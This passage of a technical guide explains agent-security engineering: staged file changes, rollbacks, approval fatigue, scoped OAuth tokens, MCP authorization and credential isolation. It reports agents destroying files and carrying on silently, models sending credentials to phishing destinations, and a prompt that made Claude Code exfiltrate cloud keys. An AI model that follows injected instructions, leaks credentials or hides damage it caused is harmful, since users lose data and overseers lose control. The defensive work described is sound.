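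Engineers have to decide what W includes. In the example, the guest's payment may change only the payments table, so a snapshot of the booking alone would still match and the wrong correction would go through. The snapshot has to cover every record that the decision relied on. If it covers too much, such as the whole bookings table, each new booking will invalidate every waiting change.

The comparison and the write also have to happen as one operation, or another change can happen between them. For a single row, the command can include the condition, for example "set the rooms to 1 where the booking number is 4471 *and the version is still 12*". If someone has changed the row, the command matches nothing. When the decision depends on several records, the database has to lock them all while it compares and writes. The booking company can put this logic in a stored procedure, a small program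 inside the database, and let the agent's account change the table only through it, so that the agent can't skip the comparison.

Zhu and colleagues require each request to carry an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the gateway detect a repeated request and avoid executing it again. This prevents duplicate actions, such as a retried refund that pays the guest twice.

### Staging an agent's file changes

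Databases have had transactions for decades, but files on an ordinary disk change as soon as a program writes to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 harnesses between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a common name for running an agent without approval prompts.) Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss. Among those that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a near miss, so these figures are a poor guide to how often accidents happen.

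The researchers then built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original unchanged, while the agent sees its own version in the usual place. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists what the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit them itself. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user before opening a sensitive file.

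Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage as part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Those changes were still waiting for the user's review, so no real file was lost. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks.

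The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. In a project with thousands of files, both the agent and the user could miss one. YoloFS didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work, though. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

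Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, have a separate language model do the review. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container, records its effects, and sends the reviewing model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes to the container; otherwise, it restores the earlier snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In one case, the reviewing model blocked a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies but had read a file of passwords and tried to connect to outside servers.

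You can't detect this kind of problem from the wording of a command. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary build files but runs whatever instructions the project contains, so in another folder it could delete the source code and its history. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of 102 tasks with damage hidden this way, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper also wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks that used a harmless version of the same tool. The researchers ran each task only once. The hidden harm was always a deleted or overwritten file, so other kinds of damage might be harder to catch.

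Caper also avoids the gap between checking and acting by running the command only once and keeping the result the model reviewed. That works because the container has no network connection and nobody else changes its files. The live bookings database has many users at once, so the company can't freeze it during a review and has to compare versions instead.

### Checkpoints and transactions

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. A checkpoint of an agent's sandbox has to include the memory of running programs as well as the files. If the system restores only the files, a running program may still rely on something it read from a file that no longer exists.

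Saving a sandbox's entire state is slow. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured about 1.1 seconds to save a sandbox in E2B and 0.4 seconds to restore it. They also found that, on average, about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files change between one step and the next, so DeltaBox saves only the differences. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top. For memory, it makes a frozen duplicate of the running program, which at first shares its memory with the original. To go back, DeltaBox switches to the old file layers and starts a new copy from the frozen duplicate.

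DeltaBox took 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore a checkpoint. Saving one took 10.83 milliseconds but caused no delay, because it happened while the agent was waiting for the model. The frozen duplicates take up memory, and without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can delete old duplicates and restore from disk instead, which takes about 9 milliseconds.

This speed is useful for agents that try many approaches and repeatedly backtrack, and for training, where hundreds of attempts may start from the same point. The booking agent would gain little from it, because the company can discard the whole VM after a failed task. DeltaBox also covers only the task's own files and programs. Dong and colleagues say it can't undo a write to a remote database without help from the database itself.

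*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that treats each command as a transaction. The system runs commands on a safe list directly, blocks those on a banned list, and copies the working folder before running any others. If a command fails after the folder has been copied, the system restores the copy. Yan reports a 100% success rate for this rollback.

The 100% success rate comes from 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, by the same calculation as for clean runs in staging. A more serious limit is that the system detects failures only by the exit code, a number that a program returns to report whether it finished normally. A command that deletes the wrong files without an error counts as a success, so the system discards the copy that could have restored them. It would often miss the hidden damage in the YoloFS and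 Caper tests for the same reason.

Yan also gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the measured times don't support that figure. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 seconds with it, which is 39% longer. Most of the difference came from copying a 250 MB folder. At the same speed, copying 25 GB would add about three minutes to every command that needed a snapshot. The agent used a model with only about 26 million parameters, so the tests are weak evidence of how the system would handle a capable agent that looks for ways around a restriction.

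*Cordon* (2026) extends the transaction to a whole task. It groups changes to local files with actions that would affect the outside world, and holds both until a single commit. If the agent edits a booking file and writes an email to the guest, the email stays unsent until the whole task passes. Delaying an outside action is usually safer than trying to reverse it.

### What no rollback recovers

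A rollback can't recall an email that a guest has read or data that a stranger has copied. The company can offset a payment with a second one in the other direction, which engineers call a compensating action. Yan gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server and then fails a later check. Restoring the agent's files doesn't stop the rental, so the software has to tell the cloud provider to shut the server down. A compensating action can fail, and it rarely restores everything. For example, a guest who waits three days for a refund may go overdrawn.

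Even a change inside the company's own database gets harder to reverse over time. For example, if the agent wrongly reduces a booking from two rooms to one and another guest then books the free room, restoring the old value would double-book that room. Before restoring anything, the rollback program should run the same comparison as a commit and pass the case to a person if other records have changed.

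The company should save the old values of each row the agent changes, so that it can undo a bad correction by restoring only those rows. If the company takes 100 bookings an hour, returning the whole database to its state two hours earlier would also erase 200 new bookings. The company should keep the old values in a table that the agent's account can't alter, and save full backups for damage too widespread to repair row by row.

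Those backups must be inaccessible with any credential the agent holds or could find, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Git, which most programmers use to keep earlier versions of their code, presents a similar problem for coding agents. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git stores its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete or overwrite. A second copy on a server protects the code only if the agent has no permission to rewrite that copy.

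The booking company can copy its backups to a separate cloud account where files can be added but not deleted for 30 days. No employee should be able to shorten that period alone, and the account's password should never be on a machine that runs the agent. The company then pays to store about a month of backups that it can't delete early. Nightly copies would still leave up to a day of bookings unprotected, so the company should also send the database's log of changes to the same account every few minutes.

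### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve irreversible actions is a weak protection when the requests are frequent, because people review them poorly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts had risen from the previously reported 93% to 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor review, since most commands are harmless.

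In a controlled study, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall. They refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own data might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with an automatic check. But the lack of stakes doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, because the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

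Anthropic has reduced the number of approval prompts in two ways. Commands that stay inside the sandbox's limits don't need approval, which Anthropic says cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) decides in the user's place.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter checks each action that the fixed rules haven't already allowed, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's first tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

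Auto mode caught about 83% of the 52 real overeager actions in those tests and missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

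In the later study, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so adding a routine human prompt after the automatic check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The booking company can estimate what routine approval would cost. The following numbers are an illustration and not a measurement:

| | Prompts a day | Review time at 30 seconds each |
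|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks with 5 prompts each | 1,000 | 8.3 hours |
| After an 84% cut | 160 | 1.3 hours |

The workload in the first row is a full-time job. The reviewer would reach the fiftieth prompt after 25 minutes and spend the rest of the day in the range where the testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands. The workload in the second row is manageable, but most of its 160 prompts still come after the fiftieth. The second row also assumes the reduction that Anthropic measured on programming work. The reduction might be smaller for the booking agent, because most of its risk is in the database, not in the files that a sandbox protects.

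### Which actions need a person

Mehta and Agarwal build Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping cloud systems running. After running it in production for a year, they conclude that human review is "the right boundary for irreversible, high-consequence actions". They argue against requiring review for every meaningful action, because then a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". They would rather make more actions safe enough to run without approval. Their judgement is based on one product, which Microsoft sells, but Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with auto mode on.

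That advice seems to conflict with the study, in which people missed most of the dangerous commands. I think both can be right, because how carefully people review an action depends on how the company asks them. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read plans and are willing to say no. A company can get more of that attention by asking rarely and showing the whole change.

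At the booking company, a program can approve a correction to one booking if the dry run shows changes only to permitted columns and the company has saved the old values. A person should decide on anything that sends money or messages outside the company, and on any correction that affects more than, say, 20 bookings. If there are four such requests a day, a reviewer can spend five minutes on each and need only 20 minutes a day. The request should show the old and new values, the number of guests affected, and what the company couldn't undo, because a raw database command would be much harder to judge.

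The agent also has to wait for the answer. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) describes three arrangements that teams call human approval. In the first, software posts a request in a chat channel, but no process waits for the reply. In the second, the program that makes the request fills in the "approved" field itself. In the third, the only real gate, the run stops before the tool call and resumes when an identified person decides. Unanswered requests should expire as refusals, and a late approval should require a new dry run because the data may have changed in the meantime.

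Fixed rules can determine which tool calls go to a person. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents a system that checks every call against written rules and decides whether to allow it, deny it or escalate it to a person. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, which would add about 1.6 seconds to a booking task with 30 calls. But the reference version doesn't yet implement escalation, so a company that adopts it has to build that itself.

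Azure SRE Agent lets customers set when it must ask for approval, through run modes and tool approval policies. Microsoft's documentation also separates the people who request an action from those who approve and execute it. This helps because the person who wants the problem fixed may be too quick to accept a risky repair. In a Microsoft demonstration, the agent offered three ways to restore an application's access to its database. The user approved the fastest, although the agent's comparison recommended it for quick repairs outside production, and the agent opened the database to public network access. That may have been fine for a demonstration, but on a live system a second person might have asked for a slower option.

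### Releasing changes gradually

A limited first run reduces the damage from faults that the dry run and the review both missed, but a smaller run is less likely to reveal them. Suppose a batch correction is wrong for 1 booking in 50, perhaps because some hotels charge by the bed. A first run of 10 bookings has only an 18% chance of including an affected booking. With 100 bookings the chance is 87%, but on average two guests will get a wrong correction. The company can do better by choosing the first 10 to cover different hotels, currencies and lengths of stay, then moving to 100 and finally to all 400.

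Engineers can use the same method when they change the agent's model or instructions. They can give the new version 10 of the 200 daily tasks, picked at random, and leave the rest to the old one. If the new version gets 1 correction in 50 wrong, it will make between one and two errors on average in the first week's 70 tasks, with a 76% chance of at least one. A full release would produce about 28 errors in the same week. If the week goes well, the new version can take 50 tasks a day and then all 200.

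The company should decide in advance what will stop the release, such as two reversed corrections or a single attempt to reach a forbidden address. If one of these happens, a program should switch all tasks back to the old version without waiting for a meeting. The company therefore has to keep the old version installed and its tests up to date, and run both versions for a few weeks after every significant change. Many companies will find a few weeks too long for a small change of wording and will settle for a day or two at 10 tasks.

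Some errors appear only after any reasonable trial would have ended. Among the file accidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed, about 10% came to light only later. A wrong room count may go unnoticed until the guest arrives, perhaps months after the agent made the change. The company should therefore keep the old values until the stay is over, even if every check passed on the day of the correction.

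## Issuing a short-lived token for one task

The company can give the booking agent a new token for each of its 200 daily tasks, with each token limited to the one booking that needs correcting.

Most such tokens come from OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing the user's password. An authorization server issues the tokens, and each service decides whether to accept them. Engineers from six companies, including OpenAI and AWS, drafted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) to advise on using OAuth for agents. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft treats an agent as a workload, a running program that needs an identity like any other.

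### From a running program to an expired token

Suppose an employee in guest support opens a ticket at 14:00 for the guest who paid for one room and whose booking shows two. The harness starts a new process for the task, and the token goes through five steps:

1. **The platform attests the workload.** A service on the company's cloud platform checks facts about the new process, such as which image it came from, which machine it is on and which account started it. If these match the company's policy, the service issues a signed document that names the process and expires soon. This is workload identity. Nobody has to store a password in the image, because the proof comes from the platform.
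2. **The harness asks for a token.** It sends the authorization server the identity document and evidence of the employee's grant, and names the service and permissions it wants.
3. **The authorization server checks its policy.** The employee must have the right to correct bookings, and this agent must have the right to act for support staff. If both conditions hold, the server signs a token with a scope, an audience and an expiry time.
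4. **The service verifies the token.** It checks the signature, the audience and the time, then compares the command with the scope.
5. **The token lapses.** At 14:20 the service starts refusing it, even if the task crashed and no program cleaned up.

The language model takes no part in issuing the token. Kasselman and colleagues say that a language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could make it disclose or misuse them.

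The fourth step needs care with databases, because many check a login only when a connection opens. A connection opened at 14:19 could stay usable for hours after the token expired. The company therefore puts a small gateway in front of the bookings database, at the one address the VM can reach, to check the token with every command.

The authorization server adds a point of failure. While it is down, running tasks can finish with the tokens they have, but no new task can start. At 200 tasks a day, an hour's outage delays about eight of them.

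Attestation also doesn't detect prompt injection. Workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", according to *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). If a guest's special request contains a prompt injection, the process still has the right image and machine, so it gets its token as usual, and only the token's limits restrict the damage.

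### The fields of one token

OAuth tokens often take the form of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of named fields with a signature. The booking agent's token might look like this, with clock times in place of the seconds since 1970 that a real token would use:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | company-auth | Names the authorization server that signed the token |
| `sub` (subject) | employee-318 | Names the person whose authority the agent is using |
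| `act` (actor) | booking-agent/task-8812 | Names the process that is acting for that person |
| `client_id` | booking-agent | Names the agent as the authorization server knows it |
| `aud` (audience) | bookings-gateway | Names the only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | bookings:read reservations:write | Permits reading the database and writing to one table |
| `booking` | 4471 | Limits writing to one booking |
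| `iat`, `exp` | 14:00, 14:20 | Give the times of issue and expiry |
| `jti` | 7f3a91 | Identifies this token in logs |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | A key's fingerprint | Says which key the sender must prove it holds |

The audience field stops a service that receives a token from using it at another service. If the mail service got hold of this token, it couldn't use it to change bookings through another gateway that checks the field.

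Most of the names in the table are standard, but `booking` is the company's own addition. It limits the damage from the worst write to one booking instead of the whole table. But the company must program the gateway to enforce it, because a gateway that doesn't recognise the field might ignore it and accept a change to any row. A batch correction of 400 bookings would need a token that lists them all, which the server could issue after a person approves the batch. The token doesn't reduce the risk of a leak much, because the agent can still read the whole database.

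The signature prevents changes to the token, but anyone who obtains the token can read it, so the example contains a staff number and no name or email address. Kasselman and colleagues suggest opaque tokens where even a staff number would reveal too much. An opaque token is a random string, so the service has to check with the authorization server to find out what the token permits. They also advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the complete token, because anyone who can read a log of complete tokens can use them until they expire.

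### Acting for an employee without posing as one

The harness could skip most of this and reuse the token that the employee received when logging in, which engineers call impersonation. The gateway would receive a request from employee 318 and could not detect that an agent made it. If the employee can also issue refunds and change room prices, the agent could do those things too.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, South (2025) writes that services often log an agent's actions as if the user had taken them. If a booking turns out to be wrong three months later, the company can't tell whether to question the employee or examine the agent. South recommends delegation, in which the token identifies the agent separately from the person it represents.

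The usual way to get such a token is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define as a protocol for swapping one token for another. The harness sends the authorization server a request with four main parts:

- a subject token, which is the employee's login token
- an actor token, which is the agent's workload identity
- the audience, here the bookings gateway
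- the scope it wants

The server replies with a new token that has the employee in `sub` and the agent in `act`. According to Descope, which sells login software, a request with only a subject token leads to impersonation, because the server has no agent to list in `act`. The employee's login token can also carry a `may_act` field, which lists the parties allowed to exchange the token. If the field lists only the booking agent and the server enforces that, another program that steals the login token can't exchange it for access to the bookings.

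Naming the agent doesn't by itself reduce what the agent can do. The server's policy has to do that, and a sensible rule is to grant only what appears in all three of these sets:

granted = requested ∩ employee's rights ∩ agent's rights

The token doesn't let an employee who can't correct bookings do so through the agent, and it doesn't give the agent an employee's right to issue refunds. If the token weren't also limited by the employee's permissions, junior staff could easily use the agent to get around their own limits.

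Some tasks, such as a nightly search for duplicate bookings, aren't done on behalf of an employee. For these, the agent can use OAuth's client credentials grant, authenticating with its workload identity to get a token in its own name. The company should still record who scheduled the job, because the token won't include that information.

Delegation is not yet common. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The rest use credentials inherited from people.

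### Cloud roles and federation

Cloud providers issue their own version of these tokens through roles. A role is a named set of permissions with no password. A program can take on a role if its workload identity matches the role's rules, and it then receives temporary keys.

Cloud providers limit how long a token can last. AWS has long allowed role credentials to last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with a default of one hour. A program that uses one role to take on another gets at most an hour. Google Cloud's equivalent tokens have normally lasted up to an hour, or up to 12 hours if an administrator permits it. Microsoft has let administrators set many access tokens to last between 10 minutes and a day, but tokens for its platform-issued workload identities have lasted up to about 24 hours. Engineers should check the current limits before designing around them. An AWS credential can be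 set to match a 20-minute task, but because of the 15-minute minimum, one issued for a two-minute task would keep working for 13 minutes after the task ended.

On AWS, the program can also attach a session policy, which can only remove permissions, when it requests the keys. The company can therefore keep one role for the agent and narrow it for each task, which is much less work than maintaining a role for every kind of correction. But cloud roles mainly control cloud resources, such as servers, storage and backups. They usually can't limit an ordinary database account to booking 4471, so the company still needs its own token for that.

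Identity federation lets programs that run outside the cloud use roles. Suppose the company's harness runs in its office. An administrator tells the cloud provider which outside issuer to trust and which workload names to accept. The harness presents an identity document from that issuer, and the provider checks the signature and returns temporary keys. Before federation, companies usually copied a permanent cloud key to the office machine, where an agent might find it.

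AI companies now offer this too. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the notes of a meeting on 3 June, links to federation guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake. The booking company may be able to replace the permanent key that its harness uses to contact the model. It may not be able to reuse the same set-up everywhere, since a chair of the group said in July that the three implementations under discussion differed, according to IETF notes.

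### Tokens that a thief can't use

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the gateway writes the agent's full token to a log at 14:05, then for the next 15 minutes anyone who can read the log can change booking 4471.

The sender of a key-bound token must also prove that it holds a particular private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token's `cnf` field. The sender never includes the private key in the request, so a thief who copies the token from a log still lacks the key needed to use it.

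In mutual TLS, the agent provides the proof while setting up the encrypted connection. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but here the agent presents one too, and the server compares it with the fingerprint in the token. Individual requests don't have to change. But Kasselman and colleagues note that this method fails when a proxy or load balancer ends the encrypted connection and starts a new one, because the service then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. A company that decrypts its agents' traffic for inspection would have this problem.

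DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, works through proxies. For each request, the sender signs a short statement with its private key. The statement contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint. To stop a thief from copying a whole request and sending it again, the service also refuses statements that are old or that it has already seen.

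A DPoP statement doesn't cover the body of the request, so a compromised proxy could replace "set the rooms to 1" with another command. HTTP Message Signatures can prevent that. In the version Kasselman and colleagues describe for workloads, the sender signs the request's method, its path and a hash of its contents.

Key-binding protects against token theft but not against an attacker who controls the agent. If an injected instruction makes the agent send a harmful command, the harness will sign it with the right key. For the booking company, whose tokens last 20 minutes and can change one booking, mutual TLS between the harness and the gateway is worth having if the platform already issues certificates. Adding DPoP to a database client that doesn't support it would probably take more work than it is worth.

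### Narrowing a token before passing it on

An agent sometimes gives part of its work to another agent. The booking agent might ask a helper to read booking 4471 and work out what the hotel should have charged. The helper has no reason to change anything, but it can if it receives the booking agent's token. The notes of the July IETF meeting describe a proposal motivated by this problem. Sub-agents commonly act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request looks to the service as if that first agent had sent it.

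The booking agent can exchange its token for a read-only one at the authorization server. This works well inside one company, but requires an extra request for each helper.

A macaroon is a kind of token that the holder can narrow without asking anyone. Researchers at Google described it in 2014. It relies on a keyed hash, written HMAC, which is a fingerprint that depends on a secret as well as on the data. The gateway has a secret key k and creates a token with the identifier n and a first condition, c₁, such as "change only booking 4471". It computes:

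s₀ = HMAC(k, n)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The booking agent receives n, c₁ and s₁. To narrow the token, it adds a second condition, c₂, "read only", and computes:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

It then gives the helper n, both conditions and s₂, but not s₁. The helper can add further conditions in the same way, but it can't remove c₂, because that would require s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. The gateway has k, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that the request meets every condition.

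The gateway has to refuse any token with a condition it doesn't understand, or that condition won't limit what the token can do. It also has to hold the secret key or ask a service that does, which is awkward when the token passes from one company to another. Macaroons let an agent narrow its own token but don't force it to, so a careless or hijacked agent may not. A basic macaroon is also still a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use.

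One request to the bookings gateway may pass through several smaller programs inside the service. If each passes the agent's token to the next, any of them could leak it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the agent's token, when the request enters the service, for a transaction token that is valid only for that transaction and its details. A program that stole the transaction token for an €80 refund couldn't use it to refund €800.

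### The rules for MCP servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. MCP's authorization rules therefore affect more agents than most formal standards do.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July version, makes authorization optional. A server that supports it over the web uses OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of OAuth that is still a draft. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output don't follow these rules. They take their credentials from the environment, where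 the agent may also be able to read them.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens and forbids a server from passing a client's token to another service. The server must get a separate token to call that service. If the booking company offered its database through an MCP server, that server wouldn't be allowed to forward the agent's token to the payment provider.

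The rules for scope are weaker. If a server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. Under the specification, that list should be minimal, but a poorly configured server could include every scope. If a token's scope is too narrow, the server lists the missing scopes and the client can request a new token, which is called step-up authorization. The client includes the scopes it requested before so that it doesn't lose them. The requested permissions therefore accumulate over a long session, and an agent that needed write access once may still have it hours later.

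An agent that acts on its own behalf may request more permissions or stop. The booking agent should stop. It does the same kind of work in every task, so a request for more permissions probably means that it has strayed from its task or an engineer has made a mistake. If a person approves more access, Kasselman and colleagues insist that the approval go through the authorization server, because clicking "allow" in the harness doesn't change what a token permits.

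### Whether OAuth is enough

None of the documents on agent identity is a finished standard. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the IETF's record for the draft, last updated on 9 September 2026. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change a great deal. In April, Otsuka and colleagues noted that the draft's security sections were unwritten. The July version has a security section, but it mostly refers readers to the specifications that the draft combines.

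The draft deliberately proposes no new protocol, on the grounds that agents are software and existing standards already cover most of what they need. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by a co-author of the draft, calls the problem an "assembly gap". At the June meeting, one reviewer, Yaron Sheffer, supported the work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". He said it didn't make clear how the OAuth parts and the workload identity parts fit together, and an engineer trying to build from it would have the same complaint.

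Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a protocol to replace it for agents. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) eliminates bearer tokens and shared secrets and has the agent sign every request. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records Hardt's view, on 1 June, that OAuth "doesn't have the right foundation for what we need", although Hardt told people to keep using OAuth where it works. AAuth then had three deployments and four more on the way. By 25 September, the draft had reached its eleventh numbered revision, but no working group had adopted it.

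Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no way to verify a chain of several steps. Token exchange lets one `act` field contain another, so a token can list the helper, the booking agent and the employee. But under the standard, services should base their decisions on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as information only. The last service in the chain therefore has to trust the authorization server that issued the final token, and can't check that each step granted no more access than the one before. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that there is no consistent way to use the `act` field across different kinds of token.

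At the June meeting, George Fletcher said that agents need a better delegation mechanism than `sub` and `act`. Fletcher had counted 32 IETF drafts on agents and delegation in six months, too many for one person to read. Some extend OAuth instead of replacing it. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover delegation over more than one step.

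Otsuka and colleagues say that each step must narrow the permissions and never widen them, but this goal is in dispute. It is reasonable inside one company, but work passed between companies can require new rights. If the booking agent asks a hotel chain's agent whether a room is free, the chain's agent has to read the hotel's room plan, which the booking agent has no right to see. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) reports that Justin Richer made a similar point in July, saying that passing work across a boundary often expands rights within a limited scope. A token whose permissions can only narrow, such as a macaroon, can't express this by itself. The chain would have to grant its agent those rights separately, and the two companies would need to agree on how to connect the two grants in their logs.

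The two sides disagree less than their proposals suggest. At the June meeting, Kasselman separated near-term repairs to existing systems from an overhaul that could take nearly a decade. South also finds that OAuth works for agents that use several tools inside one organisation while the user is present, but finds gaps when work crosses organisations, continues after the user has left, or serves several users at once. The booking agent works for one company, uses one authorization server and one database, and can identify itself when no employee is present, so the company has no reason to wait for a new protocol. A company that plans to let its agents use other companies' agents should expect to replace whatever it builds now.

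### When a service offers only a permanent key

Many services still accept only API keys that work until somebody cancels them. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agents because the keys work for anyone who holds them, don't show who is using them and are hard to replace.

South describes a practical solution, a gateway that accepts the agent's short-lived token and exchanges it for the key that the older service expects. Suppose the hotel chain that the booking company deals with issues one permanent key for checking room availability. The company can limit the risk in four steps:

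1. Ask the chain whether it supports federation or temporary tokens, since documentation for older customers may not mention them.
2. Create a key for this agent alone, with the fewest permissions the chain offers. If the chain can restrict the key to certain network addresses, list only the gateway's.
3. Store the key in the gateway, outside the VM. The next section covers how to build such a broker.
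4. Have the gateway check the agent's token on each request and forward only availability checks.

The fourth step can make up for missing scopes as well as missing expiry. PocketOS's founder said the company couldn't limit its Railway token to domain changes. A gateway holding that token could have forwarded requests to change domains and blocked requests to delete a volume.

If a database accepts only passwords, a script can create an account with a random password when a task starts, give it access to one table, and delete it when the task ends. The script could easily handle the 200 accounts a day that the company would need. However, it needs a powerful standing credential, and it has to end any open connections before it deletes an account. A second job should look for accounts that crashed tasks left behind.

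The hotel chain will still see the same key on every request, so only the gateway's log can link a request to the task that made it. If the key leaks, a thief can use it until the company replaces it. The company should therefore practise replacing the key before it has to, and confirm afterwards that the chain rejects the old one.

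## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

The booking agent's token expires after 20 minutes, but a thief's program could use it within seconds. The token is therefore safer outside the sandbox, where neither the model nor the commands it runs can read it.

A credential that the agent can read tends to spread. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) describes how a single pasted key can end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages. Most of these stores are meant to keep information, so removing the key from all of them is hard. An injected instruction or an ordinary mistake can later expose one of the copies.

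Credentials often enter the model's context through printed output. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. They found leaks in 520 skills, about 3%. Of the 1,371 accidental flaws, 1,007 came from code that printed or logged a credential, usually for debugging. When an agent runs such code, the harness adds the output to the model's context, and someone may then be able to get the credential by asking the agent for it.

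Models don't reliably protect credentials they can read. In *CredLeakBench* (2026), all seven models tested sent credentials to illegitimate destinations, sometimes when the user hadn't asked them to log in anywhere. Having the agent explicitly verify the destination could reduce leaks and help it finish genuine tasks. But agents that avoided a phishing site rarely completed the task through the real one.

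### The phishing exercise

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee received what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt ready to paste. Given that prompt, Claude Code sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

A file limit would have stopped Claude from opening the credentials, and a network limit would have stopped it from sending them. Either would have prevented the theft even though the model's judgement failed, because both work regardless of who gave the instruction. A company needs both. With only a network limit, the key still enters the context and the logs, and the agent might send it through an address on the allowlist. A file limit alone doesn't stop the agent from sending out any credential that the engineers forgot to block.

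The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. When staff shared it on internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read messages there. Staff added a canary, a distinctive piece of text that would show up if an agent had picked up the message.

### Where credentials hide

| Place | How credentials get there | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (named values that a program passes to the programs it starts) | An engineer sets a key for one program, and every command started from it inherits the key | Start the agent with an empty set and add only the values it needs |
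| Settings files, such as `.env` or `.npmrc` | Developers and tools save keys as plain text | Copy in only the files the task needs, without the keys |
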